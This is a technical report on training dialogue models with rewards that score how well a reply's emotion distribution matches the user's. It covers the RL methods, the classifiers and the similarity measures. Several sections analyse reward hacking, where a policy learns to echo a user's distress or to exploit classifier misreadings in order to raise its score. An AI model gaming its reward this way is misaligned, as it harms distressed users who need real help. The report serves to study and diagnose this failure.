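# Rewarding dialogue models for matching the user's emotions: how the training signal works and how it is gamed

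## Background: emotional replies and reinforcement learning

A similarity reward is a training signal that scores a dialogue model's reply by how closely its emotions match those in the user's message. Software estimates which emotions each text expresses, and the reply scores higher the closer the two estimates are. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The clearest case is *DELTA* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used such a score to train a counselling system.

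Suppose a user writes, "I failed the exam again. I'm scared to tell my parents and I can't stop crying." A model could echo the distress: "That's terrible. I'm scared for you, and now I'm crying too." It could offer comfort: "I'm sorry. Don't worry about your parents tonight. Stay with a friend if you can, and tomorrow we'll work out what to say." Or it could reply neutrally: "The exam office publishes the resit dates in March." Most people would probably pick the comforting reply, but training requires a program that can rank thousands of such replies without human supervision, and it is not obvious what that program should measure.

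### Why not just imitate people?

Supervised fine-tuning, the older approach, needs no scores. Developers collect conversations in which people replied well, then train the model to give high probability to each next word of those replies. Several groups have argued that this falls short for emotional conversation. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Empathy Level Alignment via Reinforcement Learning for Empathetic Response Generation*, objected that it does nothing to match the level of empathy in the generated reply to that in the human one. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, pointed to scarce counselling data, rigid dialogue structures and weak generalization. Yang and colleagues hold that supervised learning alone cannot adequately capture attunement, which means responding in a way that fits the user's emotional state, whether or not the response expresses the same emotions.

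These reasons come mostly from the introductions of papers, and they motivate the work more than they prove anything. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) supports them with an argument about how the training methods work. Imitation corrects the model one word at a time towards a specific text. Reinforcement learning judges the whole reply, and it can also push the model away from bad replies, which a collection of good examples cannot do. Lambert also describes a 2025 experiment by Chu and colleagues on following directions through city streets. After training, the experimenters changed the directions from compass points to left and right. Reinforcement learning had raised accuracy per step on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation had cut it to 1.3%. This result may not carry over to emotional replies, because a program can check whether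 a step through a street is correct.

Nobody can check a consoling reply in that way. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, call empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because it is open-ended and has no unique right answer. What counts as a good answer also changes during the conversation. In their account, a user may first need reassurance, then understanding, and eventually practical guidance. Giving the resit dates is a poor answer tonight but may well be the best one tomorrow morning. Any automatic score for such replies is therefore a substitute for a judgment that no program can make directly, and an emotion classifier is one candidate.

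### The emotion classifier

An emotion classifier is a model that takes an utterance, a voice or a face and returns a score for each emotion on a fixed list. The scores, rescaled to sum to one, form an emotion distribution. *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used list for text. Raters labeled 58,000 Reddit comments with any of 27 emotions, or with "neutral", according to what the writer seemed to express. DELTA's text classifier uses these labels.

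Demszky and colleagues also identified the words most associated with each label in their data, which gives a rough idea of how a classifier would label the three replies. "Scared" and "terrible" are among the words most typical of fear, and "crying" is typical of sadness. The user's message contains two of these words and the echoing reply contains all three. "Sorry" is associated much more strongly with remorse than with sadness, while "worry" and "stay" are typical of caring. The comforting reply would then be labelled a mixture of remorse, caring and a little sadness, and the reply with the resit dates would be labelled neutral. Modern classifiers process whole sentences, so this is only a guess at their output. If the guess is right, a similarity reward would score the echoing reply highest.

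### From a score to a changed model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces a reply by sampling one token after another. In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. It is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability of reply $y$ to conversation $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a single number for the reply. In Ma and colleagues' system, as in most of this work, the reward is given only once the reply is complete.

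Training tries to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta)$. The rule for doing so is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

At each training step, the model generates many replies. For each reply, the factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that reply more likely, and the factor $A(x,y)$, the advantage, is how much better the reply scored than a typical reply to the same message. The training algorithm multiplies the two factors, averages the products over all the replies, and moves the parameters a small step in the resulting direction. This makes replies that beat the typical score more likely and the rest less likely.

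The reward enters this formula only as a number, so any program that returns a score can supply it, and nobody has to know how the classifier works or differentiate through it. But the update does not depend on why a reply scored well, so it reinforces a reply that scores well by accident as much as one that deserves the same score.

**Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)** lets developers take several training steps on one batch of replies, which helps because generating replies takes a lot of compute. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that generated the batch. PPO corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. It then clips that ratio to a narrow band around 1, say from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a well-scored token has become 20% more likely, it stops contributing to the update, which keeps any one batch from moving the policy too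 far. To estimate the advantage, PPO also trains a value model that predicts the eventual reward at each token. This is usually another large model that has to sit in memory, but Ma and colleagues used a small extra layer on the policy instead.

**Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)**, the method in DELTA, keeps the clipping and drops the value model. It samples several replies to the same message and compares them with each other. For reply $i$ in the group,

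$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the echo receives a reward of 0.8, the comforting reply 0.5 and the neutral reply with the resit dates 0.2. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation about 0.245, so the advantages are +1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training reinforces the echo, suppresses the neutral reply and does neither to the comforting one. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation scales small differences up to the same size as large ones. GRPO can therefore turn noise of a few hundredths in the classifier's scores into a full-strength update. Lambert discusses this bias and a variant that omits the division.

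Most recipes add a brake, the **KL penalty**. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and is zero when they are identical. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the brake. The penalty is large when the policy favours text that the reference model finds improbable. Ma and colleagues included it to stop replies from becoming incoherent. According to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), its purpose is to prevent reward hacking, though some recent projects leave it out. Lambert reports the same of much recent training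 on reasoning tasks.

The KL penalty works well against gibberish but less well against repeated phrases. Suppose the reference model opens one reply in twenty with "I'm scared for you too", and the trained policy opens every reply that way but is otherwise unchanged. The KL divergence is then ln 20, or about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the penalty is only 0.03, so the habit increases the total reward if the phrase raises the similarity score by more than that.

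### Two kinds of reward hacking

Reward hacking means gaining reward in ways that do not serve the purpose the reward was meant to measure. In a standard example, repeated in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), an agent in a racing game spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking more formally in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Developers want some true objective $r^*$ but can only compute a proxy $\tilde{r}$. Hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards replies that score high on $\tilde{r}$ while $r^*$ gets worse. They treat this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people start to optimize it.

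With a similarity reward, the gap between $\tilde{r}$ and $r^*$ can open in two different places, and it matters a good deal which.

The first is a **misreading**, in which the classifier gets the reply's emotions wrong. It might label a reply such as "Scared, crying, terrible. The exam office publishes the resit dates in March" as fear and sadness, although no human reader would find either emotion in it. Lambert mentions an extreme version from ordinary reward models, where policies repeat rare tokens that happen to raise the score. According to the survey, a high proxy score goes along with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then drives the policy towards text that was rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. A classifier built on GoEmotions was trained on Reddit comments of 3 to 30 tokens, so a counselling reply of several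 sentences may already lie some way outside its training data.

The second is a **wrong target**, where the classifier reads the reply correctly but the reward favors the wrong thing. The echoing reply is ordinary text that does express fear and sadness, so it is similar to the user's message, but it is a bad reply if the user needed comfort. Lambert says of this sort of failure that the metric "was never quite right". Some writers would call it misspecification and reserve "hacking" for cleverer exploits, since the model is doing what the formula rewards. The distinction hardly matters to the user, because the reply has not improved even though its score has gone up.

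A more accurate classifier helps with misreadings but doesn't correct a wrong target. It may even make matters worse by rewarding accurate echoes of the user's emotions more reliably. A second classifier, or people labelling the reply's emotions, can expose a misreading. To find a wrong target, someone has to judge whether the reply helped, because measuring similarity again, however carefully, won't reveal it.

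### Mode collapse

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few kinds of reply. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes a policy that concentrates on a small set of high-reward responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. This follows quite directly from the objective $J(\theta)$, which does not reward variety. If one way of consoling someone earns an average reward of 0.81 and another earns 0.80, the model maximizes expected reward by always using the first.

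This collapse can happen without any reward hacking, since each reply may be good on its own. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that no score of single outputs can reveal it, because a collapsed model's outputs do well on the qualities being scored. Detecting it requires looking at many replies together.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without the KL penalty, output diversity keeps falling during training. If the starting model is reasonably capable, the penalty preserves some of its original diversity but somewhat lowers training accuracy. *DyJR* (2026), a study of GRPO-style training on mathematics and code, likewise found that the policy's randomness dropped sharply in the early steps. Both studies used tasks with checkable answers. Emotional conversation allows many acceptable replies to any message, so training can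 remove more variety there.

### Which rewards count

This report examines rewards that compare the reply's emotions with the user's. Few such rewards exist, and much of the useful evidence comes from related rewards that score something else.

*EchoChat* (2026), a spoken dialogue system, comes closest to DELTA. Its reward model scores each spoken reply 0 or 1 for whether the emotional expression matches the user's state, and scores content separately. As in DELTA, the target is the user's own state, but *EchoChat* uses a learned judge to decide what counts as a match instead of comparing two distributions.

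Rewards with a fixed target emotion are less closely related to emotion matching. They favor, for example, a calm reply whatever the user feels. Ma and colleagues distinguish between producing a reply with a specified emotion and replying with empathy. Their reward compares the model's reply with a human's reply to the same message, so it still trains a kind of imitation, but of the human's empathy rather than the exact words.

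Other rewards use a learned preference score. *Empathy-R1* (2025) scores an answer by how similar its numerical representation is to that of the user's question. Its developers trained these representations to place good answers close to their questions and poor ones farther away, so an answer can score well without sharing any of the user's emotions. Huang and colleagues instead have a language model grade replies against written criteria that change from turn to turn.

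A last group of systems rewards the model according to a simulated user's mood after the reply. *RLVER* does this, as does *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2025), which scores the simulated user's next emotion as +1, 0 or −1. Such a reward favours echoing the user's emotion only if the echo makes the simulated user feel better. Evidence from these systems about wrong targets therefore applies poorly to similarity rewards, though evidence about misread emotions applies better, at least where a classifier scores the reply itself.

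## What an emotion distribution is and how well classifiers estimate it

A similarity reward can be no better than the two emotion distributions it compares. Suppose a classifier returns 0.5 for fear and 0.5 for sadness on the message about the failed exam. The user may feel both at once, half of all readers may pick fear and the other half sadness, or the classifier may be unable to separate the two in this text. The reward is calculated the same way in all three cases, although they call for different replies.

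### A blend, a disagreement or an uncertainty

A counsellor would want to know the **blend**, the mixture of feelings in the person speaking, but nobody can observe it directly. Raters for GoEmotions could choose several emotions for one comment, which gives a little evidence of the blend, but 83% of the comments have a single label.

Disagreement among readers is easier to measure. Demszky and colleagues showed each comment to three raters, and to two more if the first three had no label in common. Developers usually keep the majority label and discard the rest as noise. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) instead treats the split as information about how differently people perceive the same text. It takes the fraction of raters who chose each label and rescales the fractions to sum to one. The resulting distribution still doesn't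 distinguish disagreement from blended emotions. It is 0.5 fear and 0.5 sadness if all three raters choose both labels, but also if one chooses fear, one chooses sadness and one chooses both.

The **uncertainty** of a classifier is the spread of its own scores over the labels. It depends on the training data as much as on the text. Some researchers use "emotion distribution" more loosely. *DSPO* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which rewards a model for naming the emotions in images, builds its "human emotion distribution" from a word lexicon and an automatic caption, without asking several people about each image.

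These meanings can give different distributions for a sarcastic message such as "Failed again. Great. My parents will love this." The user is probably frightened and ashamed, with some bitterness. Raters who see only these words might split between amusement, annoyance and neutral, as Inoshita and colleagues imagine for a sarcastic comment. A classifier could be confident and wrong, making a cheerful reply look like a match, because in GoEmotions "great" is the word most typical of admiration and "love" the word most typical of love.

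The right response depends on what the distribution represents. If the user has two feelings at once, a reply can address both. If readers disagree about the emotion, it may be wiser to ask the user. If the classifier is uncertain, the distribution may be unrelated to the user's feelings, and the remedy is a better classifier. Yang and colleagues sensibly chose full distributions instead of single labels because they preserve uncertainty and give training a smoother signal. Oddly, though, this means the highest-scoring reply is one that leaves the classifier uncertain between the same emotions, in the same proportions, as the user's message did.

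### From text to distribution

A classifier first computes a raw score for each label, called a logit and written $z_k$, which can be any positive or negative number. There are two common ways to turn logits into probabilities:

$$\text{softmax: } p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} \qquad\qquad \text{sigmoid: } s_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_k}}$$

Softmax scores sum to one across all the labels, so a higher score for one label leaves less for the rest. This suits a question with exactly one right answer. A sigmoid scores each label as a separate yes-or-no question, so several labels can score high together, or none.

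DELTA's text classifier uses sigmoid outputs. SamLowe's *roberta-base-go_emotions* describes training RoBERTa, a fairly small pretrained language model, on GoEmotions to predict several labels at once. Each of the 28 outputs is in effect an independent decision, and developers typically count a label as present if its score exceeds 0.5. These outputs are not yet an emotion distribution, because they don't have to sum to one.

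Suppose the classifier gives fear 0.9, sadness 0.5 and every other emotion near zero. Dividing by the total yields 0.64 for fear and 0.36 for sadness. Applying softmax to the underlying logits yields 0.90 and 0.10, because softmax in effect normalizes the odds, which are 9 to 1 for fear and 1 to 1 for sadness. Yang and colleagues write only that they convert logits into a normalized distribution, which could mean either method. According to its model card, Hugging Face's *opus emotion 1*, a similar classifier, should not be used with softmax because a comment can express both admiration and amusement.

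Dividing by the total discards the strength of the emotion. Scores of 0.09 and 0.05 also become 0.64 and 0.36, so slight fear can look the same as terror. The neutral label reduces this problem, since it usually scores high when the emotions score low. But GoEmotions raters also had to choose "neutral" when they weren't sure of any emotion, so a high neutral score can mean either that the text is unemotional or that its emotion is unclear.

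The scores also aren't comparable across labels. SamLowe searched for the threshold that gave each label its best F1 score, an average of precision (the share of assigned labels that are right) and recall (the share of right labels that the classifier finds). The best thresholds ranged from 0.05 for grief and relief to 0.55 for confusion, with remorse at 0.10, and using them raised the average F1 from 0.450 to 0.541. A score of 0.10 for remorse therefore supports a "yes" about as strongly as 0.55 does for confusion, yet normalization gives confusion more than five times the weight.

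Finally, the classifier never learned to predict how raters split. Before training their own model, Demszky and colleagues dropped every label that only one rater had chosen, and SamLowe appears to have used the same filtered data. A label became a plain "yes" whether two of three raters chose it or all three did.

### DeepMoji, an early instrument

An older classifier, DeepMoji, was trained on emojis instead of raters' labels. Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017), in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*, collected 1.2 billion English tweets containing at least one of 64 common emojis. They removed the emojis and trained the model to predict them from the words. Its output is a softmax over the 64 emojis. They stored a tweet with several kinds of emoji once for each kind, so that the model could learn that more than one fits.

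DeepMoji picked the right emoji 17.0% of the time, against 1.6% for guessing, and had it among its top five 43.8% of the time. These results are better than they sound because many tweets would suit several emojis equally well. After further training, it also beat earlier systems on two sarcasm benchmarks, with F1 scores of 0.69 against 0.63 on one and 0.75 against 0.72 on the other. Its distribution has yet another meaning, though, because it estimates which emoji a Twitter user would have attached. Felbo and colleagues point out that people sometimes add a cheerful emoji to soften a negative sentence.

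Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) soon used this distribution in rewards. In *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, they gave each emoji a weight and summed the weighted probabilities into a single sentiment score, higher for positive texts. One of the rewards they tried, "sentiment coherence", rose with the similarity between the user's sentiment and the bot's. It is a precursor of the similarity reward, but it reduces each message to one number, so anger and grief could count as a match. They built the combined reward for their final bots from measures that tracked users' upvotes and downvotes, and did not include sentiment coherence.

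### Mapping one set of labels onto another

DELTA has the same problem on a larger scale because it must compare the emotions in words with those in voices and faces, whose classifiers use different labels. Yang and colleagues map all outputs to eight shared emotions by adding up the probabilities of labels that belong together, so the reward depends partly on how the labels are grouped.

The reward can depend heavily on how emotions are grouped. In GoEmotions, Demszky and colleagues put grief, remorse, disappointment and embarrassment under sadness, every positive emotion under joy, and every ambiguous one, such as confusion and curiosity, under surprise. Suppose the classifier gives the comforting reply to the exam message 0.4 for remorse (because of "I'm sorry"), 0.4 for caring and 0.2 for sadness. After grouping, the reply has 0.6 for sadness and 0.4 for joy. The apology now matches the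 user's sadness, while the caring part counts as joy and therefore as a mismatch. Moving "caring" to neutral would change the reward for the same reply. DELTA's mapping may differ, but any mapping involves choices like these.

Coarser labels have the advantage that classifiers predict them more accurately. The original GoEmotions model scored an average F1 of 0.46 on the full set of labels, 0.64 on the six groups plus neutral, and 0.69 on positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral.

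In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) found a similar pattern inside seven open language models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They grouped the models' internal representations of 36,308 comments by similarity, without using the labels. The representations divided most clearly into two groups, roughly positive and negative. Fear and nervousness were among the three most entangled pairs of labels in every model, and grief and sadness were among the top eleven. The representations still contained much of the finer detail, which a simple classifier trained on them could recover.

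Classifiers do worst on rare labels. Only 39 of those comments were labelled grief and 85 nervousness, compared with 12,823 labelled neutral. At the usual threshold, SamLowe's classifier found none of the test comments labelled grief, pride or relief. Merging grief into sadness hides this weakness, but it also means treating a bereaved user and a disappointed one alike.

### How close classifiers come to human readers

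Inoshita and colleagues tested how well classifiers reproduce the distribution of human judgments. They drew 2,000 GoEmotions comments: 500 on which all raters chose the same emotion, 1,000 with partial agreement and 500 on which no two raters shared a label. Comments with full agreement and comments with no agreement each made up 25% of this sample, but they make up only 13.6% and 6.3% of the full dataset. Four language models labelled each comment 40 times, with varying amounts of randomness, and a model's distribution for a comment was the share of its answers that named each emotion. The study also tested the RoBERTa classifier that DELTA uses.

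The researchers compared each model's distribution with the raters' using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They also computed the entropy of each distribution, which measures how evenly it spreads over the labels, and checked whether a model's entropy rose when the raters' did.

| Model | Mean divergence from raters | Divergence where all raters agreed | Correlation of entropy with raters' | Mean divergence after isotonic regression |
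|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.299 | 0.10 | 0.471 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.314 | 0.235 | 0.471 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.448 | 0.228 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.561 | 0.219 | 0.500 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.537 | 0.204 | 0.518 |

RoBERTa came closest by a wide margin, which supports DELTA's choice of a trained classifier over a small general-purpose model. Its divergence of 0.299 is still a substantial error, equal to about 0.55 on the square-root scale that DELTA's reward uses. RoBERTa's scores tend to spread out where people disagree, but the entropy correlation is only 0.471, so its uncertainty is a poor stand-in for human disagreement.

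Some of this error comes from having only three to five raters per comment. Suppose half of all readers would choose fear and half sadness, and a perfect classifier returns 0.5 for each. Three raters would all choose the same emotion one time in four, and the divergence would then be 0.31. Averaged over all possible votes, the perfect classifier's divergence would be about 0.09.

RoBERTa's excellent 0.10 may be partly due to memorization, because Inoshita and colleagues do not report excluding its training comments, and about 80% of the comments with any agreement went into the training set. They also describe the classifier's output as a softmax, whereas SamLowe describes independent decisions. If DELTA normalizes the output differently, its distributions will not have exactly these errors.

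A low average error can also be misleading. Qwen3-8B beat the other three language models mostly because it chose "neutral" more often than people did and so avoided large errors. The other three chose "disapproval" far too often.

The language models agreed best with people on emotions that writers tend to name outright. Inoshita and colleagues gave each emotion a transparency score. The score combines how close the emotion's name is in meaning to the comments labeled with it and how many of those comments contain a word that a standard lexicon lists for that emotion. Across the 28 labels, this score correlated at 0.51 with the models' agreement with raters. The average correlation between models and raters was 0.47 for love, gratitude, remorse, joy and sadness, but 0.19 for neutral, realization, approval, relief and disapproval. The lexicon part alone did not reliably predict agreement,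 so keyword counting does not seem to fully explain the pattern.

This analysis covered only the language models, but SamLowe's results for RoBERTa look much the same. F1 was 0.919 for gratitude, 0.671 for fear and 0.550 for sadness, but only 0.372 for caring. This is awkward for a counselling reward, because the classifier is fairly good at detecting fear that users put into words but finds only about a third of the comments that raters labelled as caring.

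**Calibration** means adjusting a model's scores to fit observed frequencies. Inoshita and colleagues tried three methods, fitting each on four fifths of the comments and testing it on the rest. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all distributions by the same factor, barely helped. Bias correction, which subtracts each label's average excess, lowered Llama's divergence from 0.584 to 0.518 but made Qwen worse. Isotonic regression adjusts each label's scores with a separate curve that never reverses their order. It cut the divergence by 12 to 14% for three models but again made Qwen slightly worse. No corrected model came close to RoBERTa. Whether calibration would improve RoBERTa remains open, but the best thresholds for its labels differ greatly, which suggests that it might.

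### From Reddit comments to counselling replies

All these figures come from Reddit comments, the kind of text SamLowe trained the classifier on. Counselling replies differ from Reddit comments in how they use words as well as in length. On Reddit, "understand" is among the words most typical of confusion, presumably because people write "I don't understand", but a counsellor who writes "I understand" means the opposite. "What", "why" and "how" are typical of curiosity, so an ordinary follow-up question may be labelled curiosity, which a grouping like the published one would then count as surprise.

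A classifier may also confuse the writer's emotions with emotions the writer describes in someone else. GoEmotions raters labelled the writer's own emotions, whereas counsellors often describe the other person's, as in "It sounds as though you were terrified". A classifier that relies on the word "terrified" may well return fear, even though the counsellor isn't afraid. The raters also saw each comment without the surrounding conversation, and a reply such as "That makes sense" can be warm or dismissive depending on what came before it.

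A few hundred counselling replies, each labelled by several readers, would be enough to measure these errors. The same labels could improve the classifier. Demszky and colleagues showed that training on GoEmotions first and then on 100 or 200 examples from another domain, such as personal accounts of emotional events, worked significantly better than training on the new examples alone. Yang and colleagues describe their classifiers only as pretrained.

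### Adding voices and faces

The main argument for including the voice is that it can reveal fear that the words conceal. But voice classifiers are trained on very different material. DELTA uses ehcalabres's *wav2vec2-lg-xlsr-en-speech-emotion-recognition*, which was trained on the RAVDESS dataset. Hugging Face's *Speech Emotion Recognition By Fine-Tuning Wav2Vec 2.0*, which appears to be a copy of its model card, lists 1,440 recordings of actors performing eight emotions and an accuracy of 82%.

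This accuracy can depend heavily on whether the test includes voices from the training data. sbh013's *wav2vec2-ser-ravdess-optimized* reports 68.3% for a related model on three actors who were not in its training data. A much smaller model, Hugging Face's *Speech Emotion Recognition (CNN, RAVDESS)*, reached 46.1% on new speakers and mostly confused emotions of similar intensity, mixing up angry with happy or surprised, and calm with sad or neutral. Real clients are likely to be harder to classify because they do not perform one emotion at a time. The voice labels also include "calm", which GoEmotions lacks, so the mapping must either merge it with another label or leave a category that no text can match.

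Using several classifiers also changes how errors affect the similarity. A single text classifier scores both the user's words and the reply, so a bias towards "neutral" affects both and raises the similarity even when the emotions don't fit. The voice and face classifiers score only the user, so their biases shift only the user's distribution and can lower the similarity between emotions that fit.

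This could explain a gap in DELTA's results. With GPT-5.2 writing the replies, the average similarity on a scale of 0 to 100 was 60.11 to the clients' words, 36.52 to their voices and 30.58 to their faces. If these scores are similarities multiplied by 100, the distributions from the clients' words and faces must be at least 0.29 apart on average, because Jensen-Shannon distance obeys the triangle inequality. Clients may have shown emotions that they did not put into words, or one of the classifiers may have been wrong, but we can't tell which from the scores.

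During training, the voice part of the reward scores every candidate reply to a message against the same estimate of the client's emotion, so comparing replies within a group does not cancel an error in that estimate. If the voice classifier mistakes an angry client for a happy one, this part of the reward favours the most cheerful reply.

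## How similarity between two emotion distributions is measured

A reward has to be a single number for each reply, so developers must choose a formula that reduces two emotion distributions to one similarity score. Only some rankings of replies depend on that choice. The following example shows which, using four replies to the message about the failed exam, a list of four emotions, and invented probabilities.

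| | Sadness | Fear | Neutral | Caring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mirroring reply | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Evenly mixed reply | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neutral reply | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Comforting reply | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In the formulas below, $p$ is the user's distribution, $q$ is the reply's, and $k$ runs over the emotions.

### KL divergence

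The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which already appeared as a brake on training, can also compare two emotion distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log_2 \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

Terms with $p_k = 0$ count as zero. The result is never negative and has no upper limit. The values from the user's message to the four replies are 0.04, 0.84, 2.76 and infinity. The value for the comforting reply is infinite because the reply contains no fear and the user's message does.

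Swapping $p$ and $q$ changes the results. The mirroring reply stays at 0.04, but the other three become infinitely far away because each contains some caring and the user expressed none. A reward based on this direction would forbid any emotion the user did not show, which is unsuitable for counselling.

Classifiers rarely return an exact zero, but distributions built from the votes of three to five raters contain many. A common fix is to replace each zero with a tiny number. *A Circular-Structured Representation for Visual Emotion Distribution Learning* (2021), a study of the emotions that images evoke, used $10^{-10}$. With that value, the divergence from the user to the comforting reply is 7.99. Using 0.01 instead, and rescaling the reply's probabilities to sum to one, lowers the divergence to 2.69 and puts the comforting reply ahead of the neutral one, so the ranking depends on an arbitrary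 constant.

KL divergence also compares two distributions one emotion at a time, ignoring how similar different emotions are. *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* (2017) notes that it cannot reward a model that "gets it almost right". If a user expresses pure sadness, replies of pure grief and pure joy are both infinitely far from it.

### Jensen-Shannon divergence and distance

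The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the infinities by comparing both distributions with their average, $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$:

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, m)$$

The average $m$ is zero only where both distributions are zero, so neither KL term can become infinite. Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves $m$ unchanged, so the measure is symmetric. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gives a short proof that the measure is at most 1. Since $m_k$ is at least half of $p_k$, the ratio $p_k/m_k$ is at most 2 and its base-2 logarithm is at most 1. Both KL terms are therefore at most 1, and so is their average. It reaches 1 only when the two distributions have no emotion in common.

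DELTA's reward uses the square root of this quantity, the Jensen-Shannon distance, and subtracts it from one. For the comforting reply, $m = (0.4, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3)$, and the calculation runs:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) = 0.7\log_2\tfrac{0.7}{0.4} + 0.2\log_2\tfrac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.2} = 0.565 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.665$$

$$D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,m) = 0.1\log_2\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} + 0.3\log_2\tfrac{0.3}{0.2} + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{0.6}{0.3} = -0.2 + 0.175 + 0.6 = 0.575$$

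The divergence is the average of the two, 0.620. Its square root is 0.788, and subtracting that from 1 gives the comforting reply a similarity of 0.21. The same steps give 0.90 for the mirroring reply, 0.52 for the evenly mixed one and 0.26 for the neutral one, so the comforting reply scores lowest.

The usual reason for taking the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is that the result is a metric, so going from one distribution to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) chose this distance over KL divergence partly for that reason, citing Endres and Schindelin's *A new metric for probability distributions* (2003). Without the square root, the divergence is 0.31 from pure sadness to an even mixture of sadness and joy and another 0.31 from there to pure joy, but 1 from pure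 sadness directly to pure joy. With the square root, the two steps are 0.56 each and add up to more than the direct distance, which is still 1.

In a reward, the practical effect of the square root is to magnify small differences. The mirroring reply has a divergence of 0.010 from the user's message but a distance of 0.100. Making the reply an exact match would therefore raise the similarity by 0.100 with the root and by 0.010 without it.

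Small divergences are hard to interpret without a baseline. *GEMCo* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and colleagues, 2026) compared clients' emotions in 86 authored or role-played German counselling conversations with those in 124 real ones, pooling all the messages on each side, and found a divergence of 0.0036. Random halves of the real conversations differed from each other by 0.0013 on average, so part of the gap was ordinary variation. Single messages differ far more than pooled ones, so a reward that compares single replies needs its own baseline, such as the divergence between two replies that readers would judge emotionally identical.

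**The base of the logarithm** is easy to get wrong. The Jensen-Shannon distance function in SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, uses the natural logarithm by default. The maximum distance, for distributions with no overlap, is then $\sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 0.83, instead of the 1 that base 2 gives. A similarity of one minus the distance therefore never falls below 0.17. This seems to have happened in *CD-MED* (Kadyrgali, Muratbekova and Shamoi, 2026), a method for comparing the emotions in books, films and songs. The paper reports a Jensen-Shannon similarity of 0.1674 between a happy song and a sad one whose emotions did not overlap. That is $1 - \sqrt{\ln 2}$ to four decimals, although the paper's written formula contains no square root and would give 0.31 with natural logarithms or 0 with base 2.

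Yang and colleagues don't state which logarithm base they used. With natural logarithms, the four replies would score 0.92, 0.60, 0.38 and 0.34. The order and the GRPO advantages stay the same, since rescaling the rewards doesn't affect them. But readers need to know the base to compare scores between papers.

Like KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon measures don't account for how similar two emotions are. If the user's distribution is all sadness, a distribution that is all grief gets a similarity of 0, the same as one that is all joy, unless the developers have merged grief into sadness beforehand.

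### Why an exact match scores highest

With one user distribution, the similarity $1 - \sqrt{\text{JSD}(p,q)}$ reaches its maximum only when the reply's distribution is identical to the user's. The proof needs one fact about logarithms: $\ln x \le x - 1$, with equality only at $x = 1$. Summing over the emotions with $p_k > 0$, and using natural logarithms, which only changes the scale,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,m) = -\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{m_k}{p_k} \;\ge\; -\sum_k p_k\left(\frac{m_k}{p_k} - 1\right) = 1 - \sum_k m_k \;\ge\; 0$$

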